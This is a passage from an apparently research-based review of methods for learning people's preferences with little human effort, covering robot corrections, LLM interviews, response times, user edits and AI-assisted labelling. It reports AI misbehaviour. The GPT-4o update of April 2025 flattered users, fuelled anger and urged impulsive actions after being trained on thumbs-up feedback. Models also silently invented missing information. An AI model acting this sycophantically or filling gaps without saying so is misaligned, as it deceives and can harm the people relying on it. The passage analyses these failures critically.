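*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws more cautious conclusions from what a person leaves unmentioned. In its driving task, a person can turn the steering wheel and say "Stay away from the cones". The turn may also take the car closer to a puddle, and a system that learned only from the steering might infer that the person likes puddles. QuickLAP uses the remark to decide which feature the correction was about, and leaves the weights of the other features nearly unchanged instead of pushing them towards zero.

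A language model reads the remark and estimates how much each weight should change and how clearly the person has expressed this. For each feature,

new weight = old weight + (v × physical change + suggested change) / (1 + Λv)

where v is the uncertainty of the remark and Λ is how firmly the system holds on to the old weight. For a feature the person mentioned, Λ might be 1. If the remark is clear and v is 0.1, the update takes 91% of the suggested change and 9% of the physical change. If the remark is vague and v is 9, it takes 10% of the suggested change and 90% of the physical one. "Be careful" can therefore still be useful if the person also turns the wheel.

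Fifteen non-experts tried the method in a driving simulator. Combining speech and steering gave more accurate rewards than steering alone (p = 0.040) or a version that updated the reward only from speech (p = 0.015). Participants also found the combination more understandable and collaborative than steering alone. They did not find it significantly easier to use, and Abi Nader and colleagues note that giving two kinds of input at once is not necessarily easier.

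In simulation, the remarks alone had worked about as well as the combination, but the simulated users' remarks matched the features. Real participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature in the reward. This is also a reason to be cautious about the kitchen study, whose participants had seen example phrases that matched the robot's features.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses missing objects and features with FLEX, a system that uses corrections to edit the list of features in the reward. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop, extend it to other electronics so the person doesn't have to give a separate correction for the phone, and remove a feature about a bowl that no longer seems relevant. But removing a feature the person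 didn't mention is a stronger response to silence than QuickLAP's, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or unusual preferences. FLEX also needs demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters, and it doesn't distinguish "away" from "even further away".

Twelve people gave FLEX and two other methods five typed corrections each. They rated FLEX significantly better than both alternatives at understanding what they meant. It also had the highest average rating for ease of use, but not significantly so. Experts had supplied the demonstrations for the test with a physical robot, so the participants' ratings don't reflect that work.

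The effort of a correction also depends on how often people have to repeat it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot saves corrections as reusable skills instead of learning a reward. Participants first correct the robot as it places a cup on a table. They then supervise the robot, with or without its saved skills, as it places a box on a shelf. This lets the researchers measure whether the earlier corrections reduce the later work.

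In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about before asking for demonstrations. The researchers compared this with a plain request for demonstrations and with a request that followed a display of the robot's current behaviour. They expected the explanations to help people give more useful demonstrations, which might mean the robot needs fewer of them.

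## Free-form language interpreted by a language model

A robot that learns from short corrections can handle only the kinds of remark its developers prepared it for. A large language model can produce some interpretation of almost any remark, even one that names no object, speed or distance, because its training text covers far more situations than a developer could record. People can then say whatever comes to mind, but the model has to infer what they meant, and its interpretation can be wrong even when it is fluently worded.

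### From a remark to a decision tree

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao describe a system for robots that fetch things for people with paralysis. The robot has three settings: how fast it moves, how often it tells the user what it is doing, and how far away it stays. Suppose someone watches it work at the default settings and says, "that scared me, it's too fast!" A language model could translate this directly into a rule that the robot should move slowly when it approaches, but in pilot tests direct translation introduced severe logical errors. It can also miss the person's reason for wanting a slower robot, such as being unable to move out of the way or needing to feel safe.

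The system therefore looks for the reason first. It gives Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the remark, the person's medical background, and a description of one phase of the task, such as driving to the counter. The model sorts this information into categories from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard for describing what patients can do and need. Muscle weakness counts as a "client factor", the layout of the kitchen as a "context", and a daily routine as a "performance pattern". Feeling unsafe is also a client factor, under "values and beliefs", so the frightened person's remark probably belongs there.

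The model then writes a default for each setting, with exceptions and reasons. For this user, it might write:

DEFAULT speed = medium; IF the robot is approaching the user, THEN speed = low, BECAUSE the approach frightened the user

It does this for every phase of the task, taking its earlier conclusions into account. It then turns the rules into one decision tree per setting. The tree for speed would branch on whether the robot is approaching the user, giving "low" if it is and "medium" if it isn't. The robot's ordinary software applies the chosen values within its own safety limits, so a misread remark can make the robot unpleasant but shouldn't make it exceed those limits.

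Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so the system runs the whole procedure ten times. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores each set of trees. Shankar and colleagues chose a model from another company because models tend to favour their own output. GPT-5.1 gives each tree 1 to 5 points on each of three criteria: every question tests a single observable condition, the yes and no branches are distinct, and every path ends in a permitted setting. A set of three trees can therefore score at most 45. The system picks the set with the highest score, or the earliest if there is a tie. If none of the ten is perfect, the system stops and refers the case to a person.

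This check covers only structure, and the second model is prompted to ignore the clinical reasoning, so a tree that made the robot speed up as it approached the frightened user could get all 45 points. The system also doesn't use disagreement among the ten runs. If six runs slowed the robot only near the user and four slowed it everywhere, the remark was probably ambiguous, and one short question to the user could clarify it.

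### Ten people and three methods

Shankar and colleagues compared the burden of three methods with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke or spinal cord injury. The participants watched recordings of a robot fetching objects in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. Each used all three methods, in an order that varied from person to person.

| Method | What the person did | Average time |
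|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose levels for the robot's settings in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free language | Watched the task in phases and commented by speech or text | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons | Chose between pairs of configurations | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 pairs |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken about 112 minutes, or 18 times as long as the free-language feedback. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73. Most people can say 73 words in about half a minute, so those who spoke their comments probably spent much of the six minutes watching the robot.

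Free language scored better than comparisons on all six subscales of NASA-TLX, which measures workload. Compared with the questionnaire about the robot's settings, participants rated free language as less mentally and physically demanding and felt that they had performed better with it, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher averages to one participant who used free language right after the comparisons and was still exhausted. Without this participant, free language also had lower average effort and frustration than the questionnaire. The explanation is plausible, but the comparisons could also have tired people who did the questionnaire next, and leaving out one participant doesn't correct for that. Because one person can reverse the effort and frustration results, the data don't settle whether free language or the questionnaire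 is less work.

Shankar and colleagues write in their abstract that free language "significantly" reduces workload compared with traditional methods, but they give no test statistic. The claim may well be true of the comparisons. For example, if all ten people rated free language as less work, a sign test would give p = 0.002. There is much less reason to believe the claim is true of the questionnaire.

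The ratings also compare half an hour of work with six minutes of work. Participants could have made eight or nine comparisons in the time that free language took, and they might have found that quite bearable.

### A weak opponent and a strong one

The study did not use active selection to choose its comparisons, so the system couldn't skip questions whose answers it could already predict. Few developers would ask someone with limited movement to judge every possible pair. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active selection requires too much interaction, but they did not test this claim.

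They chose exhaustive comparison because preferences can depend on combinations of settings. Someone might generally prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet hate a fast, silent robot because it startles them. But a ranking of whole configurations can represent this person's preferences, with the fast, silent robot at the bottom. Eighteen configurations form exactly 153 pairs. If all the pairs came from one such set and the person's preferences were consistent, a knockout tournament would find the favourite in 17 comparisons, or about 12 and a half minutes. That is still twice as long as free language took, but far less than the 112 minutes for exhaustive comparison.

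The questionnaire is a stronger competitor, since it was two minutes faster than free language and also required little effort. Shankar and colleagues argue that questionnaires don't scale, because researchers have to write new questions for every new capability or situation. This is true, but their system also needs a developer to list the robot's settings, the permitted levels and the phases of the task. A short program could turn the same list into a questionnaire.

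The argument is more convincing when it concerns the user's time. Three settings in seven situations make 21 choices, each of which took participants about 12 seconds if they made all of them. At that pace, a robot with ten settings would need 70 choices and about 14 minutes, but a person speaking freely could still mention only what bothered them. The language model would then have to guess more of the settings. This was already a problem in the study, because the shortest comment was four words long and the system had to produce trees for all three settings.

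### Checking the interpretation

Shankar and colleagues did not compare the robot behaviour that the three methods would have produced. Their reasons are that the comparisons were incomplete, and that questionnaires yield values for particular situations while their system yields general rules. The second reason is less convincing, because a general rule still gives a definite value in each situation. They could have applied each person's trees to the questionnaire's seven situations and counted how often the result matched that person's choice. Mismatches would have identified situations to examine further, though not which method was wrong.

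They did check the system in several other ways:

| What the researchers checked | Who or what they used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reasoning followed the framework and the comments | Three occupational therapists | Ratings within one point of each other on 93.3% of 30 items |
| Whether the trees matched the written rules | Two experts | All 42 rules matched |
| Whether the second model caught structural faults | 360 deliberately altered sets of trees | Correct scores 96.94% of the time |
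| Whether the rules suited the participants | The ten participants | Mostly favourable; 86.7% agreement within one point |
| Whether the rules were safe and matched the comments | The same three therapists | Mostly favourable; 90.0% agreement within one point |

The experts' check and the altered trees are good evidence that the later stages work as intended. The agreement percentages are less informative because they measure how close the raters' scores were on a five-point scale. If everyone picks 4 or 5, agreement is 100% whatever the quality of the rules.

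The therapists' favourable ratings suggest that the rules matched what people had said, but a therapist reading a transcript can't tell what a participant forgot to mention. The therapists also criticised the system for not using a person's diagnosis to adjust settings before the person had commented on them. Doing so could save the person effort, but people with the same diagnosis may want quite different things.

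The participants know best what they want, but their approval is an easy test for the rules to pass. Each participant judged the rules made from their own comments without seeing anyone else's, and before the robot had carried them out. In Wu's experiment, people often defended a chatbot answer they hadn't chosen, so people may also approve of a rule that slightly misrepresents them. A better test would show each participant their own rules beside someone else's, without labels.

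Shankar and colleagues also did not formally compare the system with a version without the clinical framework. The framework may well help, but the evidence for this comes from their pilot tests.

A similar system for robot navigation has much the same gap. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at pictures of situations and described their preferences for route length, speed, and distance from people and obstacles. Language models turned these comments into rules and then into numerical weights. Participants rated the rules and the explanations, but the robot did not use the weights during the study.

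Researchers can measure accuracy directly if they assign participants a preference in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* used this method to test FLEX, the system that edits a robot's list of features. Participants saw the robot's path next to the correct one on a screen and typed corrections until the two matched. FLEX had learned the assigned preference by the end of the sequence. This shows that it can interpret real people's wording, but the owner of a new robot wouldn't have a correct path to look at.

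### Letting the model ask the questions

When a comment leaves too much open, the model can ask for more. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences for five minutes. At each turn, the researchers gave the model a description of the task and the conversation so far. They told it to write the most informative question it could, on something it hadn't yet covered, in plain and "bite-sized" form. They tried three kinds of question:

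- Test cases: "Are you interested in the following article?", followed by an invented headline and description.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health.
- Open-ended questions, such as what the person's hobbies are and why they like them.

The model relied on the instruction to be informative and did not calculate information gain or the value of an answer. In early trials, the researchers also let people talk freely with a model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or lost track of the task.

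The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, which served as the model's prompt. Others labelled real articles as interesting or not. Each participant used only one method.

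Afterwards, participants answered yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the interview, prompt or labels to predict the probability of a yes. The score for each case was the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer. Suppose the model gives each of three articles a 0.5 probability of a yes before the interview, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 after it. If the person wants to read only the first, the scores after the interview are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Their average is 0.63, a gain of 0.13.

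For the main results, Li and colleagues tracked this gain minute by minute and took the area under the curve, which gives higher scores to methods that learn early. They excluded the time people spent waiting for the model to write a question. Excluding it is fair if faster models will soon remove the delay, but waiting was part of the burden for these participants.

The score also rewards the model for overstating its confidence. If the model is 60% sure that someone will like an article, its expected score is 0.52 if it reports 60%, but 0.60 if it reports 100%. An interview that makes the model more confident can therefore raise the score without giving it any new information. In a revised version of the paper with the same title, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) also report a measure without this problem, based on how well the model separates the cases people accept from those they reject.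 Interviews still generally did better, but the gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and the results varied more.

In the 2023 version, interviews beat written prompts in seven of ten settings on the time-based score and in six of ten on the final score. (Three kinds of question on three subjects make nine settings, so it isn't clear where the tenth comes from.) Yes-or-no questions beat prompts on all three subjects, though the result for stealing bread was not statistically significant. The 2025 version emphasizes open-ended questions more, which matched prompts on stealing bread and beat them on the other two subjects. Both versions use the same 388 participants, so the 2025 version is a further analysis of the same experiment, not a replication.

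### What the interviews cost people

Li and colleagues measured effort with one item adapted from NASA-TLX, asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how mentally demanding the conversation or the writing had been. People generally found interviews less demanding than writing a prompt, particularly when they only had to judge test cases or answer yes or no. The researchers also write in the abstract that interviews took less effort than labelling examples, but they don't stress this in their main results, and they name labelling among the less demanding activities. Yes-or-no questions look like a good compromise, since they were easy to answer and worked better than prompts on every subject.

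Writing a prompt is hard partly because people don't know what they are leaving out. Participants who wrote prompts rated how well they had covered the important issues, then rated this again after seeing the test cases. On a seven-point scale, the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for prompts about articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for prompts about stealing bread. One person wrote that email addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". For email addresses, the model predicted people's answers slightly less well with their prompts than with no information about the people, though the difference may be due to chance.

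In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Everyone had up to 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling comments, writing rules, and writing a prompt for a language model. Prompts produced better filters sooner, mainly because they caught more of the comments that people wanted to remove. But labelling took less mental effort, and it seemed easiest when people knew what they disliked but couldn't define it. Rules suited people who wanted to block a specific topic.

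One reason for the better prompts may be that the participants had first labelled 100 comments as a standard for judging the filters. They had therefore seen many typical cases before writing, whereas Li and colleagues' participants saw the test cases only afterwards. Seeing a few examples first might help people write better prompts in general. Even so, improvement often stopped within the first five minutes, and many people ended up pasting misjudged comments into their prompts. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues suggest that a future system could propose prompts based on a person's labels, so that people would not have to put an intuition into words.

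*DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains a model to help people work out what they want. In its user study, 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of a model. Those who used the trained version spent less time and were more satisfied on average. Of these, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with special instructions. If each group had 25 people, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. The time saving is more interesting, as long as people weren't simply accepting the model's ideas sooner.

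### Training a better interviewer

Li and colleagues' interviewer had no special training in asking questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained one on simulated conversations, using 25,500 combinations of a task and an invented person. One model asked questions, and a second played the person. A third, given the person's preferences, wrote a good response to the task. The researchers then trained the first model on the questions that made this response more probable. After two rounds, its responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

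*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. The researchers start with a complete description of a user, generate questions that the description answers, and remove the answers one at a time. They then train a model to recover the missing information by asking questions. They report that this training improved the model's "funnel questions", which start broad and become more specific.

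Training of this kind can be misleading if simulated people answer differently from real ones. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, the ranking of the methods was similar for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgments. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with simulations by GPT-4o and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from accurately reproducing people's behaviour. Simulated people also don't get tired, so training with them doesn't reward an interviewer for being brief unless the developer adds a penalty for each question.

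### When the model misreads people

An interviewer that asks too many follow-up questions on one topic can waste the person's time. Li and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Mixtral, an open-weights model, and its predictions were about as good as GPT-4's. But when one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about almost nothing else for more than ten turns. The participant finally asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked how running might build resilience in an emergency.

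*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) has a similar example about restaurants. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with general questions and soon discovered that the user avoided spicy food, while a smaller model from Mistral asked about specific dishes and wasted two turns. Starting with broad questions is a sensible default, but two anecdotes can't show how often models get stuck.

The opposite mistake is to ignore what the person has said. *LLMREI* (2025) describes a model that interviews clients about what new software should do. About half of its questions depended strongly on earlier answers. The others could perhaps have gone on a form, which people can fill in at their own pace. Raters still judged its communication skills slightly better than those of human interviewers in an earlier study.

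A model can also misunderstand a clear answer. One of Li and colleagues' participants answered "no" when GPT-4 asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". The researchers describe the first answer as noise, and report that it led GPT-4o to predict that the person would reject the address. But the two answers are consistent, because someone who doesn't require a period can still allow one. GPT-4o seems to have treated "not required" as "not allowed". Newer models may be less prone to this mistake, although in this case the older GPT-4 made the right prediction.

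When information is missing, models sometimes supply it themselves. *Beyond Facts* (2025) tested models on tasks with some information removed. In one task, models had to judge how well a response used an article to answer a query, but the query was left out. Models often judged how well the response summarised the article instead, without pointing out the omission. When the article was missing, some invented one. These were not preference tasks, but a remark like "be careful" also leaves information out, and if a model fills it in without saying so, the person has no stated assumption to correct.

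People can prevent some misreadings with a few more words. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models fix faulty answers after short, simulated complaints. Without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 81.7% of cases. A blunt "Wrong." raised this to 84.9%, and a brief reply that named the problem but not the solution raised it to 90.9%. The blunt reply lowered the success rate in one of the four groups of cases behind these averages. If real users get similar results, asking them "which part?" after a complaint would probably be worth the extra few seconds.

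It isn't always clear which answer a complaint refers to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined feedback that users give during ordinary conversations with chatbots. The researchers assumed that each remark was about the latest reply, but acknowledged that users sometimes want to revise something earlier. Training on this feedback improved a model's results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

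Users can easily spot some mistakes, as when one participant in the *DiscoverLLM* study complained that "the AI removed all of an idea, when I asked it to adjust it." Other mistakes are less obvious, and people may be less likely to look for them after the assistant has interviewed them. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might offer the professional installation a person had asked for, but after their deadline.

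People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Their recommendations fit their preferences better, which may partly explain why they accepted them more often, but the faults were just as serious. A robot's owner could easily make the same mistake with a neat list of rules based on their own words. A system could mark the settings it guessed so that the owner knows which ones to check.

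## Feedback collected without extra questions, and labels handed to AI models

Even a short interview interrupts people. But people also reveal their preferences without being asked, through how quickly they choose, how they edit a draft and what they type after a bad reply. Developers can also have an AI model judge most cases and ask people about only a few. Both methods save people work, but the signals they produce are easier to misread than a direct answer.

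### Quick choices and slow ones

Someone who sees a robot swing a full cup over a laptop rejects the clip at once, but hesitates between two nearly identical paths. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. Let u be the difference in reward between A and B, and let the thresholds be a for choosing A and −a for choosing B. Then

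P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a sensitivity of 2a. In the second, tanh is a function that levels off at 1 as the preference for A grows. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(au), so

u / a = average choice / average decision time

The table shows what the model predicts when a is 1.

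| Difference in reward | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 s |

In the last two rows, the person almost always picks the better option, so telling the rows apart from choices alone would take a couple of hundred repeated choices. The decision time, however, halves between them. Response times therefore add the most information when the question is easy. Using them could reduce the person's effort, because a system that sees only choices has to ask about close pairs to learn how strong a preference is, and those take longest to answer.

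*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the drift-diffusion model in a system that has limited time to find a person's favourite option. The researchers started with three datasets of real choices and response times. In one, 42 people chose between small gambles on food. In another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. The researchers fitted the model to each person and used it to simulate new answers, with 300 runs per person for each method and time limit. In all three datasets, using choices and response times together identified the favourite more reliably than using choices alone. But the simulated answers followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, which favours a method derived from it.

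A real response time also includes the time a person needs to take in the options, which averaged about 0.75 seconds in the food data. If the system doesn't subtract this time, the strongest preference in the table looks only 1.3 times as strong as the one above it, instead of twice as strong. Leaving it in did little harm in the simulations, probably because finding a favourite requires only the right order. Subtracting it matters more for chatbot answers, where reading can take far longer than deciding and varies with the length of the text.

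Distraction makes a strong preference look weak. If someone with a difference of 4 glances at their phone for two seconds before answering, the formula gives a strength of about 0.44. Shen Li and colleagues acknowledge that attention varies in online work and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers. This would make the signal take more effort to collect.

Fatigue can cause the opposite error. A tired person who wants to finish may lower their threshold and choose on less evidence. Suppose the difference in reward is 1 and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5. The person picks the better option 73% of the time instead of 88%, but their average decision time drops from 0.76 seconds to 0.23, and the estimated strength of their preference doubles. A system that assumes a constant threshold would therefore treat the least careful answers as the strongest preferences. This is a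 realistic concern because the free-text group in Shahriari and colleagues' experiment sped up as the quality of its answers fell.

### From simulated times to real ones

The method also averages several answers to the same question, which most systems can't afford to collect. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid this. They first fit a rough reward model and predict how long each choice should take. They then train the final reward model to minimise the average of

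(choice − (time − predicted time) × rough difference − new difference × predicted time)²

where each difference is the estimated reward of A minus that of B. The middle term corrects for a choice that was faster or slower than predicted. Its main benefit is that small errors in the predicted times have almost no effect on the learned reward.

The method estimated rewards more accurately than estimating them from choices alone, including in a test on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of generated images. However, Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the choices and response times, even for Pick-a-Pic. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a model can't always infer a new person's preferences from examples of their choices alone, but it can if the examples include response times. Its proof also assumes the drift-diffusion model, and that several annotators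 share exactly the same preferences.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that the same annotator answers faster when a preference is stronger. The method uses only the order of the response times. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, training pushes the reward gap in the first pair above the gap in the second. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training.

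The method did poorly with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgements per pair. They used agreement among the four judgements as a stand-in for the strength of a preference. The correlation between agreement and response time was −0.05 overall and −0.08 within a single annotator's answers, where −1 would mean that faster answers always went with stronger preferences. Response time depended much more on the length of the text (0.47). The annotators also rated and justified their choices, and the researchers think this may have obscured the relationship. When they compared times across annotators, the results were worse than with random rankings. They suggest that habitually fast annotators may have been careless, in which case the method treated their haste as a sign of strong preferences.

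Agreement worked better as a signal, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points and matching ordinary training there with about 30% fewer pairs. But four people had to judge every pair, so this saves human effort only if the developer was going to collect several judgements anyway. Given the real-data result, developers have little reason to use response times for long texts. Response times seem more promising for quick choices between pictures or snacks, but a test should use those of the people whose preferences the system is learning, over a session long enough to tire them.

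### What people change in a draft

An assistant that drafts emails gets feedback whenever its user changes a sentence before sending. As the subtitle of *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) indicates, an edit can serve as preference, supervision or reward. The developer can treat the edited text as preferred to the original, train the assistant to imitate it, or apply a penalty that grows with the amount of editing.

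The penalty is usually the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Suppose the assistant writes "I am writing to request the report by Friday" and the user changes it to "Please send the report by Friday". The distance is 5 if we count in words, with two substitutions and three deletions. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* instead counts in the word fragments that language models work with. An unedited draft has a penalty of zero.

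When a user shortens an AI-drafted email to a colleague, the edit doesn't show whether they want all emails to be shorter or only those to this colleague. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) presents CIPHER, an algorithm designed to infer the preference behind such edits. CIPHER uses the inferred preference to write later responses, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. It outperformed other methods on two tasks, but GPT-4 played the user in both, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work. Unlike a simulated user, a real person may be short of time and send a mediocre email because fixing it isn't worth the effort. The system would then record the draft as having no faults.

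Edit distance also measures effort badly. Deleting an 80-word paragraph counts as 80 edits but takes a second. Changing "the drug is safe" to "the drug is not safe" counts as one edit, though the user may have spent ten minutes checking.

Timings from image labelling show the same problem. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of research on corrected image outlines, describes a study by Benenson and colleagues (2019) in which annotators could make up to four correcting clicks in each of three rounds. Rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three, perhaps because annotators who stopped at three had spent time looking for a fourth mistake. Rounds with no clicks still took about four seconds, because people have to inspect an outline before accepting it. A count of corrections would record that work as zero. To estimate how much effort its drafts take,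 an assistant should measure reading time as well as edits, although distraction can distort reading time just as it distorts response time.

### Complaints, thanks and silence

People who don't edit a chatbot's answer often react to it in their next message. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) turns that message into a score. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" contribute up to 1. If the message has little in common with what came before, the system reduces the score, since the user may have moved on.

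The system then compares the score with a running average for that user. Suppose one person says thank you after almost everything and averages 0.8, while another rarely does and averages −0.2. A score of 1 is only 0.2 above average for the first person but 1.2 above for the second, so the second person's thanks count for much more. The system shifts its picture of the user towards the stored preferences it used in the reply when the score is above average, and away from them when it is below.

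Keyword matching can mistake a new request, such as "Find the incorrect dates in this list", for a complaint because it contains the word "incorrect". *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses a language model to sort follow-up messages into new requests, praise, and repeated attempts with or without feedback. If someone writes "shorter, and leave out the history", a model can rewrite the earlier answer accordingly, and the developer can train on the improved version. Combining these rewrites with a description of each user gave the highest overall score of the methods compared on real conversations, 54.9%, with 60.3% on opening requests and 52.6% on follow-ups.

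It is less clear how much of such a gain comes from the user's feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that when a strong model used a complaint to rewrite a weaker model's answer, the result was not necessarily better than a new answer the strong model wrote without the complaint. A study of learning from complaints therefore needs that comparison too, or the developer may credit users' feedback for an improvement that came from the stronger model.

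Silence is also hard to interpret, because someone who stops replying may have what they wanted or may have given up. The people who comment may differ from those who don't. A study can pay a random sample of people to answer, but a company that relies on voluntary reactions learns mostly from users who like to react.

### Thumbs up, and the GPT-4o episode

A button makes reacting easier but gives less information about the user's reason. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives examples from a model that predicts how likely a chatbot's reply is to receive a "Love" reaction. When a user expressed gratitude, the model scored a reply wishing them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity" above a plainer goodbye. When a user was unhappy, it scored a reply with a list of resources above one that ended by asking what was wrong. When a user had just greeted the chatbot,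 the high-scoring reply was "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Perhaps the model learned to associate hearts with farewells because people often leave one as they say goodbye.

OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

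The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs score the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the thumbs have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.4. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

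OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

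The episode doesn't show the effect of the thumbs feedback alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

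Lowe's caution seems right for thumbs up as a direct reward, since people can easily approve of an answer that is bad for them. Thumbs down may be safer because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong. A developer could use it to find answers for trained annotators to examine. This would require more human work than training on the clicks directly, but only on a small share of conversations.

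### Letting a model label most cases

AI models can also make the comparisons. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with a general-purpose language model that labels all the data according to written instructions. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and uses its scores to find labels that are probably wrong. People correct those labels, then the developer retrains the reward model and repeats the process.

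Suppose the language model has labelled A as better than B, but the reward model, fitted to all the labels, scores B higher by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A should win only 12% of the time, so the label looks like a mistake and a developer can send it to a person to check. This works for isolated errors, but if the language model consistently favours long answers, the reward model learns the same preference and the comparison won't flag those labels. To catch consistent errors, a developer also needs people to check some labels chosen at random. If people would disagree with 10% of all the labels, an estimate of that rate from 200 random checks would usually fall between 6% and 14%. At 20 seconds each, the checks would take a little over an hour.

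*RLTHF* reports results comparable to fully human annotation with most of the human effort removed. A developer with a fixed budget also needs to know whether choosing cases carefully beats choosing them at random. If a model has mislabelled 2,000 of 10,000 pairs and the budget covers 1,000 human checks, random checks fix about 200 errors, assuming people always answer correctly. If half of the flagged labels are wrong, checking flagged pairs fixes 500. But *RLTHF* selects cases that are hard to annotate, and these may take people longer. If they take twice as long, the hours needed for 1,000 random checks cover only 500 flagged pairs and fix 250 errors, which is hardly better than random checking. A fair comparison should therefore hold human time equal as well as the number of labels.

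### Choosing who should answer

The system can also choose the case and the annotator together. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* describes a method by Yan and colleagues (2011) that looks for the lowest value of

η × (log-odds of the current prediction)² + expected noise of the annotator

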